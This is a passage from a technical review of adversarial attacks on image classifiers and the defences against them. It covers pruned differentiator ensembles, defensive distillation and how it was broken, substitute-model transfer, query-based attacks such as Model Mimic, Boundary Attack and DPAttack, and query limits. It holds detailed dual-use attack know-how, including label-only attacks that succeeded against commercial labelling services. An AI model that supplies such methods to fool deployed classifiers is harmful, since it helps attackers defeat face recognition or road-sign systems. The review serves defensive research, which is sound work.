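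In the 2019 version, every differentiator voted on every image, and a class needed all K − 1 of its possible votes to win. This was practical for the five-class tasks in those tests, which needed only ten differentiators, but 83 classes would require running 3,403 differentiators per image. The two-phase version runs six models per image, including the student.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of differentiators by building ones that distinguish three classes. Each covers three pairs of classes, so an owner would need at least a third as many. But a network that has to recognise more classes uses more of its neurons, which leaves fewer to prune. On faces, untargeted attacks succeeded 13.0% of the time against two-class differentiators and 45.0% against differentiators for three randomly chosen classes. Grouping the classes by clustering lowered the rate to 21.5%. Both kinds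 of three-class differentiator were 95.0% accurate, compared with 98.9% for the two-class ones.

### Why five models can catch an error

Abbasi and Gagné had already combined specialised classifiers in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017). They assigned each specialist a subset of the classes, based on which classes adversarial examples tended to confuse. They also trained a generalist on every class. Wu and colleagues use the student to select the specialists, but Abbasi and Gagné decided not to use their generalist this way because adversarial examples usually fool it.

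As a result, the differentiators that check a wrong answer have usually not been trained on the right one. Suppose the image shows Carol and the attack makes the student answer "Alice". Each of the five differentiators drawn to check that answer separates Alice from one other person, but only one of Alice's 82 differentiators separates her from Carol. The five include that one about 6% of the time.

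The check can still work because it only has to detect a wrong answer, not find the right one. Five models that guessed at random would all choose Alice only once in 32 tries. Without pruning, the five would probably all agree on Alice, because they would share the copied layers in which the altered image resembles her. Pruning makes them less likely to agree, and the system rejects the image if even one differs.

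### How it compares with earlier defences

On the face task, the defence cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 99.8% to 8.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 91.6%. Wu and colleagues also retested the neuron-distance defence, which left the untargeted success rate at 79.0%. Wang and colleagues had measured 91.45% on their own retrained face student, so the neuron-distance defence did little against untargeted attacks in both tests.

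The 2019 comparison used only five classes and put every differentiator to the vote.

| Defence on the student | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Randomly dropped pixels | 81% | 13% | 86% |
| Neuron distance | 95% | 21% | 79% |
| Differentiators | 98% | 1% | 4% |

The neuron-distance defence has the same untargeted success rate here as in the later comparison, so the two figures may not be independent measurements.

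The differentiators remained effective when the attacker matched other layers of the teacher or changed the image more. In the 2019 traffic-sign test, the attack's success rate stayed at or below about 10% whichever layer the attacker chose. Against an undefended student, the rate rose sharply when the attacker targeted layers near the last copied one. Ordinary FGSM was a weaker attack, succeeding about 27% of the time against undefended students and almost never against defended ones.

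The comparison with neuron distance is not quite fair, because only the differentiators can reject an image. A student retrained by the neuron-distance method must classify every image, and each wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. A fairer test would also let that student reject its least confident answers, up to the same loss of clean accuracy. This might narrow the gap between 79.0% and 8.5%.

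### What rejection costs

The differentiators can block the student's answer but can't replace it, so all the lost accuracy comes from rejecting correct answers. Out of 1,000 clean face images, the student alone identifies 981 correctly. With the checks, the system returns 916 of those correct answers and rejects the other 65. Someone logging in by face can try again after a rejection, but a car that rejects its classification of a stop sign needs another way to decide what to do. For a person trying to avoid recognition, a rejection may be as good as a wrong name, unless the system raises an alarm.

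The number of checks has to stay small because each one lowers accuracy on clean images. If the five differentiators make mistakes independently, each must be right about 98.6% of the time on clean images to give 91.6% overall. At that rate, using ten would lower clean accuracy to about 85.5%, and requiring all 82 relevant differentiators to agree would accept only about a third of clean images.

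Redrawing the five differentiators for every image may also help a persistent attacker, who gets a new draw each time they resubmit the same image. If each adversarial image fools about 61% of the 82 relevant differentiators, its chance of fooling all five is roughly 0.61⁵, or about 8.5%, which matches the measured rate. The attacker would then succeed within 20 tries about 83% of the time. But the same rate could also arise if a few images fooled every differentiator and the rest fooled almost none, and then resubmitting wouldn't help. An owner can limit the risk by restricting repeated attempts.

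### Time and memory

The defence raised setup time from about 25 minutes to 36 and memory use by about 3%. Inference time rose nearly fourfold, from 0.54 seconds to 2.11, which matters more for a car reading road signs than for a face login. The small increase in memory is plausible if the differentiators share the teacher's frozen weights, since each would then need to store only its own final layers and which of the shared weights to switch off.

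The setup time is harder to reconcile with the number of models. Eleven extra minutes for 3,403 differentiators is about 0.2 seconds each. Wu and colleagues reported in 2019 that building one took less than ten minutes. At ten minutes each, the whole set would take more than 23 days on one machine. Reusing the activity records and building the models in parallel would save time, but it is unclear whether the 36 minutes covers every pair. The owner of a model with many classes could check that figure by timing a few differentiators before relying on it.

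### Attackers who know about the pruning

All the results so far come from attackers who optimised against the original teacher and ignored the differentiators. An adaptive attacker could build their own pruned models and look for an image that fools both the student and those models. *Adversarial Example Defenses (2017)* used this approach against Abbasi and Gagné's specialists. Small changes to handwritten digits made the generalist and every relevant specialist agree on the attacker's chosen class.

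Wu and colleagues tested their own defence against attackers who know how it works. These attackers used that knowledge to make their adversarial examples, rather than relying on the unmodified teacher alone.

| What the attacker knows | Untargeted success |
|---|---|
| The teacher only | 8.5% |
| The defence, but not its pruning ratios | 40.0% |
| Enough to reproduce the pruned models | 80.1% |

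Wu and colleagues nevertheless state that the defence stays robust when attackers know about it. They argue that the pruned models depend on the owner's private training data, so knowing the method doesn't reveal which filters and connections remain. The 40.0% gives this claim limited support. It is well below the 99.8% for an undefended student, and an attacker who also has suitable training data is a demanding test. But nearly five times as many adversarial images get through as before. At 80.1%, the defence does no better than neuron distance did against an attacker who hadn't adapted.

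The claim therefore depends on keeping the pruning ratios secret, which is weak protection. In 2019, Wu and colleagues noted that suitable ratios fall within a small range. This made the defence quicker to develop, but it also leaves an attacker fewer values to try. The owner has to choose ratios that preserve accuracy on clean images, and an attacker with similar images could tune their own models the same way.

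An attacker may not need to guess the exact ratios either. Wang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, used pruned versions of a model the attacker already holds to make targeted examples transfer better. Here, the attacker could prune the teacher in many different ways and search for one image that fools all the resulting models. Such an image should depend less on any particular filter, and the differentiators exploit that dependence. This might raise the 40.0% without any leak from the owner, but measuring the increase would require a direct test.

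Wu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an owner could add randomness to the pruning. This would make exact copies harder to build, but the owner can't vary the pruning freely, because pruning too little leaves a differentiator easy to fool and pruning too much makes it reject legitimate images. The randomness also has to change which inputs fool the models, since hiding the chosen version adds little protection if an attacker can find images that fool nearly every usable version.

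## Defensive distillation and the attacks that got past it

Papernot and co-authors proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* in 2015, several years before the other defences appeared, and presented it at a security conference in 2016. They wanted to flatten the student's gradients, not to make the student differ from its teacher. In this defence, the owner deploys the student and no longer needs the teacher, so the student is always the target. The attacker's surrogate is usually some other network.

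### The procedure and its first results

The teacher and student have the same architecture. The owner trains the teacher on labeled images, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100, and records the teacher's output probabilities for every training image at that temperature. The student then trains on those probabilities, also at T. When deployed, the student runs at temperature 1.

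The original paper tested this with a targeted white-box attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA uses the gradients of the output probabilities to find the most influential pixels and changes them drastically, a few at a time. It could alter up to 112 pixels, about 14% of an MNIST image. The table shows its success rate over 900 attempts per model, with each example made and tested on the same network.

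| Temperature used in distillation | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence did little harm to accuracy. At a temperature of 20, clean accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. It never fell by more than 1.37 points at any temperature.

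Distilling at temperature 1 gave almost no protection, which suggests that the benefit came from the temperature and not from learning from a teacher. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, later supported this by training a single network at a high temperature without a teacher and running it at temperature 1. It matched a defensively distilled network in accuracy and resistance on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

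### Why the gradients shrink

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and an image of A. Let m be A's logit minus B's. At temperature T, the probability of A is

$$P_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

An ordinary network trained at temperature 1 might reach m = 5, which gives A a probability of 0.993. At a temperature of 20, a network needs m = 100 to give A the same probability. Training at a high temperature therefore produces much larger logits, and they stay large when the owner sets the temperature back to 1.

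At temperature 1, the loss for the correct label is −log P_A, and its input gradient has length

$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| = (1-P_A)\,\|\nabla_x m\|$$

In the ordinary network, 1 − P_A is about 0.007, while in the distilled network it is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if the distilled network's margin m is 20 times as sensitive to the image, its gradient is smaller by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, so P_A rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 17. The gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to move the image.

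Real distilled networks behave much like this. On CIFAR-10, the original paper found average gradient values below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images at a temperature of 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. The paper explained this differently, suggesting that high-temperature training made the network less sensitive and that the weights preserved this at temperature 1. Its derivation showed that raising the temperature shrinks the gradients if the logits stay fixed, but distillation changes the logits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that, on MNIST, distillation at a temperature of 100 raised the average total size of a network's logits from 5.8 to 482.

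The larger logits don't necessarily move the boundary between the classes, which lies where m = 0. If a student's logits were exactly 20 times those of an ordinary network, the two would give every image the same label, and the same adversarial examples would fool both. A real student isn't an exact scaled copy, but the example shows that gradients can vanish without any gain in robustness.

### The white-box defence fails

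The original paper argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker aware of the defence could adapt to it. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that defensive distillation also stopped FGSM. That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) adapted a standard attack by scaling the logits down before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack achieved targeted success on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

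*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents stronger attacks that work directly on the logits and succeeded every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with the distillation temperature (−0.05). Distillation only slightly increased the changes an attacker needed. For a randomly chosen target class on MNIST, the average number of altered pixels rose from 16 to 19.

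The defence had seemed much stronger. The original paper estimated that an attacker would have to change 14.08% of an MNIST image's pixels, or about 110, to reach the easiest wrong class. This is so close to the 112-pixel limit that it probably reflects where JSMA stopped. Carlini and Wagner needed to change an average of 10 pixels to reach the easiest class.

Their attacks may have been more elaborate than necessary. Katzir and Elovici point out that an untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, whose gradient has vanished, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class, whose gradient has not. In the two-class example, the gradient of −log P_B with respect to B's logit is P_B − 1, which is close to −1. In their two-class version of MNIST, with a distillation temperature of 30, untargeted FGSM failed but targeted FGSM succeeded. JSMA is also targeted, but it fails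 because it also needs the correct class's gradient.

Carlini and Wagner's targeted version of FGSM failed on their ten-class distilled networks even after they divided the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why. Katzir and Elovici go too far in concluding that blocking targeted white-box attacks would destroy a network's ability to learn. A large gradient at the logits doesn't mean that a small change to the image can move those logits far enough for the attack to succeed. Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially distilled MobileNetV2 learned its task and still classified about half of the test images correctly under PGD.

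### A substitute trained on the target's labels

Black-box attackers don't need the student's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate, which they call a substitute, using only the labels the target returned for images they sent it. Four of them had helped develop defensive distillation.

The attacker begins with a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit. They ask the target to label them and train a substitute F on the answers. Each image x then yields a new one,

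$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big)$$

where F_c is the substitute's output for the label c that the target gave x, and λ is a small step, usually 0.1. These new images lie in directions in which the substitute's answer is changing, so their labels help it learn where the target's class boundaries are. The attacker sends them to the target, adds them to the training set, and trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

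Even an inaccurate substitute can produce adversarial examples that transfer. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind without seeing the classifier's architecture or training method. One substitute started from 150 test images and reached only 81.20% accuracy, but the hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made with it. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It reached 67.00% accuracy, and the hosted model misclassified 78.72% of its examples. Both attacks allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large limit that is practical mainly because MNIST images are so simple.

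As far as the researchers knew, none of the hosted services used defensive distillation, so they trained distilled MNIST students themselves, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on a student, but it succeeded at all three temperatures when they generated the examples on an undistilled substitute and tested them on the student. They published the results as curves across perturbation budgets rather than as a single rate, so the 84.24% from MetaMind does not measure success against distillation.

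The scaled-copy example explains why temperature made so little difference. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change any label, so an attacker who trains only on labels would get the same substitute from the scaled network as from the original. The attacker trains and runs the substitute at an ordinary temperature, so its gradients are usable.

### High-confidence examples

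Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could transfer examples to a distilled student without training a surrogate on its answers. They made examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and tested those on the student. Writing Z_i for the logit of class i and t for the target class, their attack seeks a small change to the image that also minimises

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

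With κ = 0, the attack can stop as soon as the target class is as likely as the next most likely class. With κ = 20, the target's logit must be 20 higher than the next highest, which makes the target about 485 million times as probable as that class. An example that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross another model's slightly different boundary. A larger margin makes this failure less likely.

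For comparison, Carlini and Wagner first trained two undistilled MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and reached nearly 100% at κ ≈ 20. They then replaced the second network with one distilled at a temperature of 100. Transfer from the undistilled network reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

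Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder. The attack doesn't set a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and a larger margin generally requires a larger change, so the attacker probably had to alter the images more. But on MNIST, an attacker could still make the changes needed for transfer. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence make high-confidence examples on an undefended model and show that they don't transfer to the defended one. The equivalent test for similarity unpairing would make high-confidence examples on the published student and test them on the teacher.

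### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" for the problem they had found with their own defence. Inputs that fool a masked model still exist, and an attacker can find them using another model's gradients.

The gradient account of transfer estimates an attack's damage from the target's gradient at the original image. That gradient is almost zero for a distilled student, so the account wrongly predicts that attacks from any surrogate will do little damage. In the two-class example, suppose a change to the image lowers the ordinary network's margin from 5 to −1. The same change lowers the scaled network's margin from 100 to −20, and its loss rises from almost 0 to about 20. The loss is flat around the original image and steep beyond the boundary, so the gradient at the original image doesn't reliably predict the effect of a finite step.

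Researchers can detect masking by comparing direct attacks on the target with attacks that use examples made on a substitute. White-box access can't be a real disadvantage, because an attacker who has it can always ignore the weights and use the substitute. If the substitute's examples work better, the direct attack is missing some adversarial examples that exist. Papernot and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training show this pattern. They trained networks on FGSM examples with changes of up to 0.15 or 0.3 per pixel, then attacked them with FGSM both directly and through a substitute.

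| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Success, made and tested on the hardened network | Success, made on a substitute and tested on the hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training on the smaller changes made the network look much safer under direct attack than it was. Training on the larger ones brought the success rates of both direct and black-box attacks close to 1% for an attack of the same size. When the attack used larger changes than the training had, direct attacks again succeeded more often than black-box ones. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defences should aim to resist changes of a realistic size, because resistance to tiny ones can come from gradient masking alone. But FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might still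 succeed even when both rates are low.

### An older release as surrogate

A company that raises the distillation temperature to strengthen its model may already have given attackers a surrogate. In *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, then made targeted adversarial examples on some of the networks and tested them on others.

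Their attack uses only output probabilities. In principle these are enough, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, but very small probabilities can be lost to rounding. If the margin is about five times the temperature, as in the two-class example, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ at a distillation temperature of 5, which a 32-bit number can hold. At a temperature of 100, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero, so its logarithm is useless. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the image at every step, which raised the success rate at a temperature of 5 from about 20% to over 85%.

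The table gives the success rates for some of the pairs.

| Made on a student distilled at | Tested at 5 | Tested at 20 | Tested at 50 | Tested at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 66.6% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| 20 | 46.6% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

An attacker facing the student distilled at temperature 100 would succeed 26.6% of the time by attacking it directly and 78.8% of the time by producing the examples on the student distilled at temperature 5. (Elsewhere the paper puts the direct rate at about 35%.) Across the table, the success rate depends heavily on which student the examples were produced on and little on which student is attacked. A higher temperature made it harder to produce adversarial examples on a student but hardly helped that student resist examples produced on others, which is consistent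 with gradient masking.

The figures are all multiples of 1/90, apart from rounding, which suggests only 90 attempts per pair. A rate of 78.8% would then have a margin of error of about 8 points, though the gap between 26.6% and 78.8% is much too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues concede that the attack isn't strictly black-box, since the attacker needs access to a second, weaker model. They suggest that an attacker could have this access if a provider upgrades an old release or sells versions that balance accuracy and security differently. Withdrawing the old version doesn't help if an attacker has already saved examples made on it.

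### The extended version

In their reply, *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted both failures and lowered the temperature to 1 throughout for both teacher and student. The student learns from the teacher's uncertainty and can assign suspicious images to an extra "outlier" class.

To measure uncertainty, the owner passes each training image through the teacher 20 times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and calculates how much the logits vary. Let r be this variance divided by the largest variance in the training set. The student's label for the image is then

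$$\text{correct class: } 1-\alpha r, \qquad \text{outlier class: } \alpha r$$

with α = 0.9 in the main test. An image with half the maximum variance gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. Above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, so the owner is teaching the student to reject some genuine images. A further term in the loss is meant to help against very small perturbations. As in the original method, the owner never has to generate adversarial examples.

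On MNIST, the defended student had a clean accuracy of 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images. White-box attacks fooled the undefended network more than 90% of the time. The student correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large share of the FGSM and JSMA examples whose straight-line distance from the original was below 4. At distances above 5, the changes began to alter the digits themselves. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack still evaded the defence at some settings.

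Papernot and McDaniel also ran black-box attacks from two kinds of surrogate, one undefended and one trained with the new defence. Both had the student's architecture and training data, which favours the attacker. The error rates were similar to those under white-box attack, and the student was somewhat more likely to flag the black-box examples as outliers. This is evidence against masking, which black-box attacks had exposed in the original method, because the surrogates did not reveal a weakness that direct attacks had missed.

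Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST, so it does not establish a general repair. Resistance declined as the perturbations grew. The targeted attacks aimed for one of the ten digits and included no term for avoiding the outlier class. An adaptive attacker would probably add one. In terms of Carlini and Wagner's loss, it would require the target's logit to exceed the outlier's by a wide margin on several surrogates at once.

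### How later work regards it

Five years after the extension, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still listed defensive distillation as a countermeasure but said it "seems to succumb" to the substitute attack. The tutorial attributes this to gradient masking and presents the extended version as an attempt to avoid that problem. Its wording is cautious given the evidence, since white-box attacks had also reached 100% success against the original method. A model owner choosing a defence today has little reason to use defensive distillation. Adversarially robust distillation takes far more computing, but it trains the student on attacked images, which is meant to move the decision boundary. Defensive distillation left that boundary almost unchanged.

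## Attackers who train their own copy or search by queries

Similarity unpairing and the retraining defences separate a model from one known relative, so they only affect attacks that use that relative. In the earlier example, lowering the relative's cosine with the target from 0.6 to 0.1 cut the rise in the target's loss from 1.2 to 0.2. But the target's gradient still has length 4, so an attacker who takes the same step of length 0.5 using a new surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.0, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.33. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without a surrogate can find an equally good direction for a single step with about 1,024 random queries.

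### Distilling the hidden target

The Model Mimic Attack of Lukyanov and colleagues trains surrogates by distilling the hidden target, which acts as the teacher and must return class probabilities. The attacker sends it a few images, including the image x that they want it to misclassify, and trains a student on the answers. They then run PGD on the student to make several altered versions of x and send these to the teacher. The attack has worked if the teacher gives one of them the same wrong label as the student. Otherwise, the attacker adds the altered images and the teacher's answers to the training set, trains another student, and repeats the attack.

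Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute to learn the target's class boundaries in general. A Model Mimic student only has to copy the target near x, which is a much smaller task.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually succeeds if three assumptions hold. T denotes the teacher's probabilities, S_i denotes those of the i-th student, and δ is the largest allowed distance from x.

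- Every student can learn well enough to give each of its training images the teacher's label and to match every class probability to within ε/4.
- The difference S_i − T changes by at most β per unit of distance near x, with the same β for every student.
- The attack on each student always finds an adversarial example within δ of x.

Under these assumptions, some student S_N, after a finite number of rounds N, yields an adversarial example that also fools the teacher.

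The idea of the proof is that the examples eventually run out of room. They all lie in a bounded region, so they can't stay far apart forever, and at some point a new example z_N lands within ε/(4β) of an earlier one, z_M. The student S_N trained on z_M, so it matches the teacher there to within ε/4. Moving from z_M to z_N can add at most another ε/4:

$$\|S_N(z_N)-T(z_N)\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\beta\,\|z_N-z_M\| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

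The published proof gives the looser bound ε, which is still enough. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the student assigns "gibbon" a probability of 0.7 and "panda" 0.3. The teacher must then assign "gibbon" at least 0.6 and "panda" at most 0.4, so it makes the same mistake.

The last step works only if the student's leading class is ahead by more than 2ε. The attacker chooses ε at the start, but the lead depends on a student they haven't trained yet, and PGD may stop just past the boundary, where the lead is small. The proof must therefore also assume that the students make their mistakes with some minimum confidence.

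The theorem does not imply that an attacker can break every model. If a teacher classifies every image within δ of x correctly, the theorem's conclusion is false for that teacher, so at least one of its assumptions must be false. For instance, one of the students might have no adversarial example close enough to x.

The theorem also doesn't limit how many rounds the attack can take. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and in that many dimensions more than 10⁹²⁴ examples can fit around x with every pair more than δ/2 apart. The proof alone would allow the attack to take that many rounds. The theorem also doesn't cover services that return only a label, and Lukyanov and colleagues say that extending it to them would take significant changes.

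### What the attack cost in practice

The experiments needed far fewer queries than this. The target was a ResNet50, and the attacker made the examples on either a ResNet18 or a small convolutional network. The table gives the average number of queries before the first success. The first five attacks listed are earlier ones, and the figures for MCG and one figure for NP-Attack come from other papers.

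| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | at least 300,000 | at least 300,000 |
| NES | 3,578 | 4,884 |
| Square Attack | 368 | 193 |
| NP-Attack | 500 | 325 |
| MCG | 130 | 48 |
| Model Mimic, ResNet18 student | 530 | 407 |
| Model Mimic, small student | 32.8 | 24 |

Model Mimic could change each pixel by at most 0.05, while several of the other attacks had a limit of 0.1, which puts Model Mimic at a disadvantage. Other parts of the comparison favour it. The averages cover only successful attacks, so a run that never found an example doesn't raise them. The count for the ResNet18 student may also leave out some queries, because the attacker began with 600 labelled images on CIFAR-10 but the reported average is 530. Adding those 600 queries would bring the total to 1,130. The same correction would matter little for the small student, which began with ten images.

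The target was also fairly weak, with a clean accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18 reached 94.75% on CIFAR-10. A better-trained target might take more queries to fool.

The theorem requires students with enough capacity, but in the experiments larger students did worse. A ResNet34 student needed 4,160 queries against the same CIFAR-10 target, probably because a large network needs many more labelled images to imitate a target well. The attack also reached its round limit without a single success when the small student began with only five images and added five per round.

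Lukyanov and colleagues also fixed the total at 200 queries and varied how many went into training. Among the attacks they counted, 66% to 74% fooled the CIFAR-10 target and 84% to 90% fooled the CIFAR-100 target. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 66% with ten training images and 68% with 170. It was 74% when the attacker had only enough queries left for about 13 attacks. Most of the success therefore seems to have come from the first student, with little added by the repeated distillation that the proof depends on.

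### A student with two teachers

An attacker can distill public models instead of sending queries. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, trained a ResNet-18 student from two teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. They attacked the student and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a GoogLeNet that was not used in the distillation. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10.

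In one version, the student switched teachers every four epochs, and in the other it matched both at once. The usual alternative is to average the teachers' outputs and attack them as an ensemble. The table shows how often each model's adversarial examples fooled the GoogLeNet and how long PGD took to make 10,000 of them.

| Examples made on | Success with one-step FGSM | Success with PGD | PGD time |
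|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet teacher | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers as an ensemble | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student, alternating teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| Student, both teachers at once | 83% | 93% | 32 s |
| The GoogLeNet itself (white-box) | 88% | 100% | 176 s |

With PGD, the alternating student did almost as well as the ensemble and took about a sixth of the time. With one-step FGSM, it beat the ensemble and came within two points of the white-box attack. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the student's gradient at the original image points in nearly the same direction as GoogLeNet's, although the student never received any of GoogLeNet's outputs. If so, the gradients of unrelated models can be closely aligned, and a provider can't prevent that by changing the models it publishes.

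The speed is less impressive than it sounds because a ResNet-18 is much smaller than the two teachers together. The times also leave out the student's training, so the saving only matters to someone who makes many examples.

The evidence that distillation improved transfer is also thin. The experiment had no ResNet-18 trained on labels alone for comparison, and the table shows the student settings that worked best against the target. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 cut the alternating student's PGD success from 95% to 85%. The changes to the images were large, averaging about 25 brightness levels out of 255, roughly three times the limit of 8 in many CIFAR-10 tests. Still, the ResNet-50 teacher's examples fooled the GoogLeNet 93% of the time, so the attacker did not need a model with a similar architecture to the target's.

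### Searching with labels alone

Some query attacks use no surrogate. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced one, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker needs only the label that the target model predicts. They start with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and move it gradually towards the original image. At each step, they try a small random move that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small step closer. They keep the new image only if the target still misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, they start from a real image of the chosen class.

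This makes the Boundary Attack a good test for gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues ran it on defensively distilled students for MNIST and CIFAR, making and testing each example on the same network. The table gives the median squared change per pixel that the attack needed.

| Network attacked | Ordinary | Defensively distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0036 | 0.0042 |
| CIFAR | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

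After taking square roots, the changes were about 8% larger on the distilled MNIST network and 52% larger on the CIFAR one. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation did not significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR increase is some gain, but the typical change was still less than one brightness level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The Boundary Attack's drawback was the number of queries it needed. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it used about 1.2 million predictions per image before it stopped improving, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations. Many of the Boundary Attack's queries went into shrinking a change that was already hard to see, so an attacker who only needs an inconspicuous change could stop much earlier.

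### Query costs in 2026

Later attacks need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPAttack, which also uses only labels and no surrogate. It chooses its first direction from the frequencies present in the image, without querying the target, and then improves that direction by reversing it in whole patches instead of pixel by pixel. The table shows untargeted success on 200 ImageNet images with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The attacks queried the target ResNet-50 directly, so these results don't involve transfer. ADBA was the best earlier method in most of these tests, and HopSkipJump is an older one.

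| Queries allowed per image | DPAttack | Median queries in DPAttack's successes | ADBA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 20 | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 20 | 49.5% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 29 | 87.5% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 36 | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| 3,000 | 100.0% | 39 | 99.0% | 23.0% |

DPAttack also worked on commercial image-labelling services. With the same limit on changes, it succeeded on every test image against Google's service, with a median of 21 queries, and on 75% of them against Tencent's.

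Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call the number of queries prohibitive and a major obstacle to practical use. They sought the smallest possible change in straight-line distance, whereas DPAttack can stop as soon as it gets within a fixed limit. The number of queries depends heavily on how small the change has to be and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks are harder, and their initial direction isn't designed to move the image towards a chosen class. An attacker with an informative surrogate may need fewer queries, since Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, used surrogate gradients to speed up label-only attacks too.

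Adversarial training makes these searches harder. With up to 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet WideResNet 48.5% of the time, about half its rate on the ordinary ResNet-50. The two architectures differ, so training may not explain the whole gap, but the gradient account predicts an effect like this. If the target's gradient shrinks from 4 to 2, a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.5 raises the loss by only 0.5, however the attacker found it, and the correct class still has a probability of about 0.55.

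### Limiting queries and hiding scores

A provider can make attacks harder without changing its model. The simplest way is to limit queries, but the limit would have to be tight, since DPAttack needed only 50 queries to succeed on more than half of the images. A limit per account could also inconvenience ordinary customers, and an attacker could get around it by spreading the queries over several accounts.

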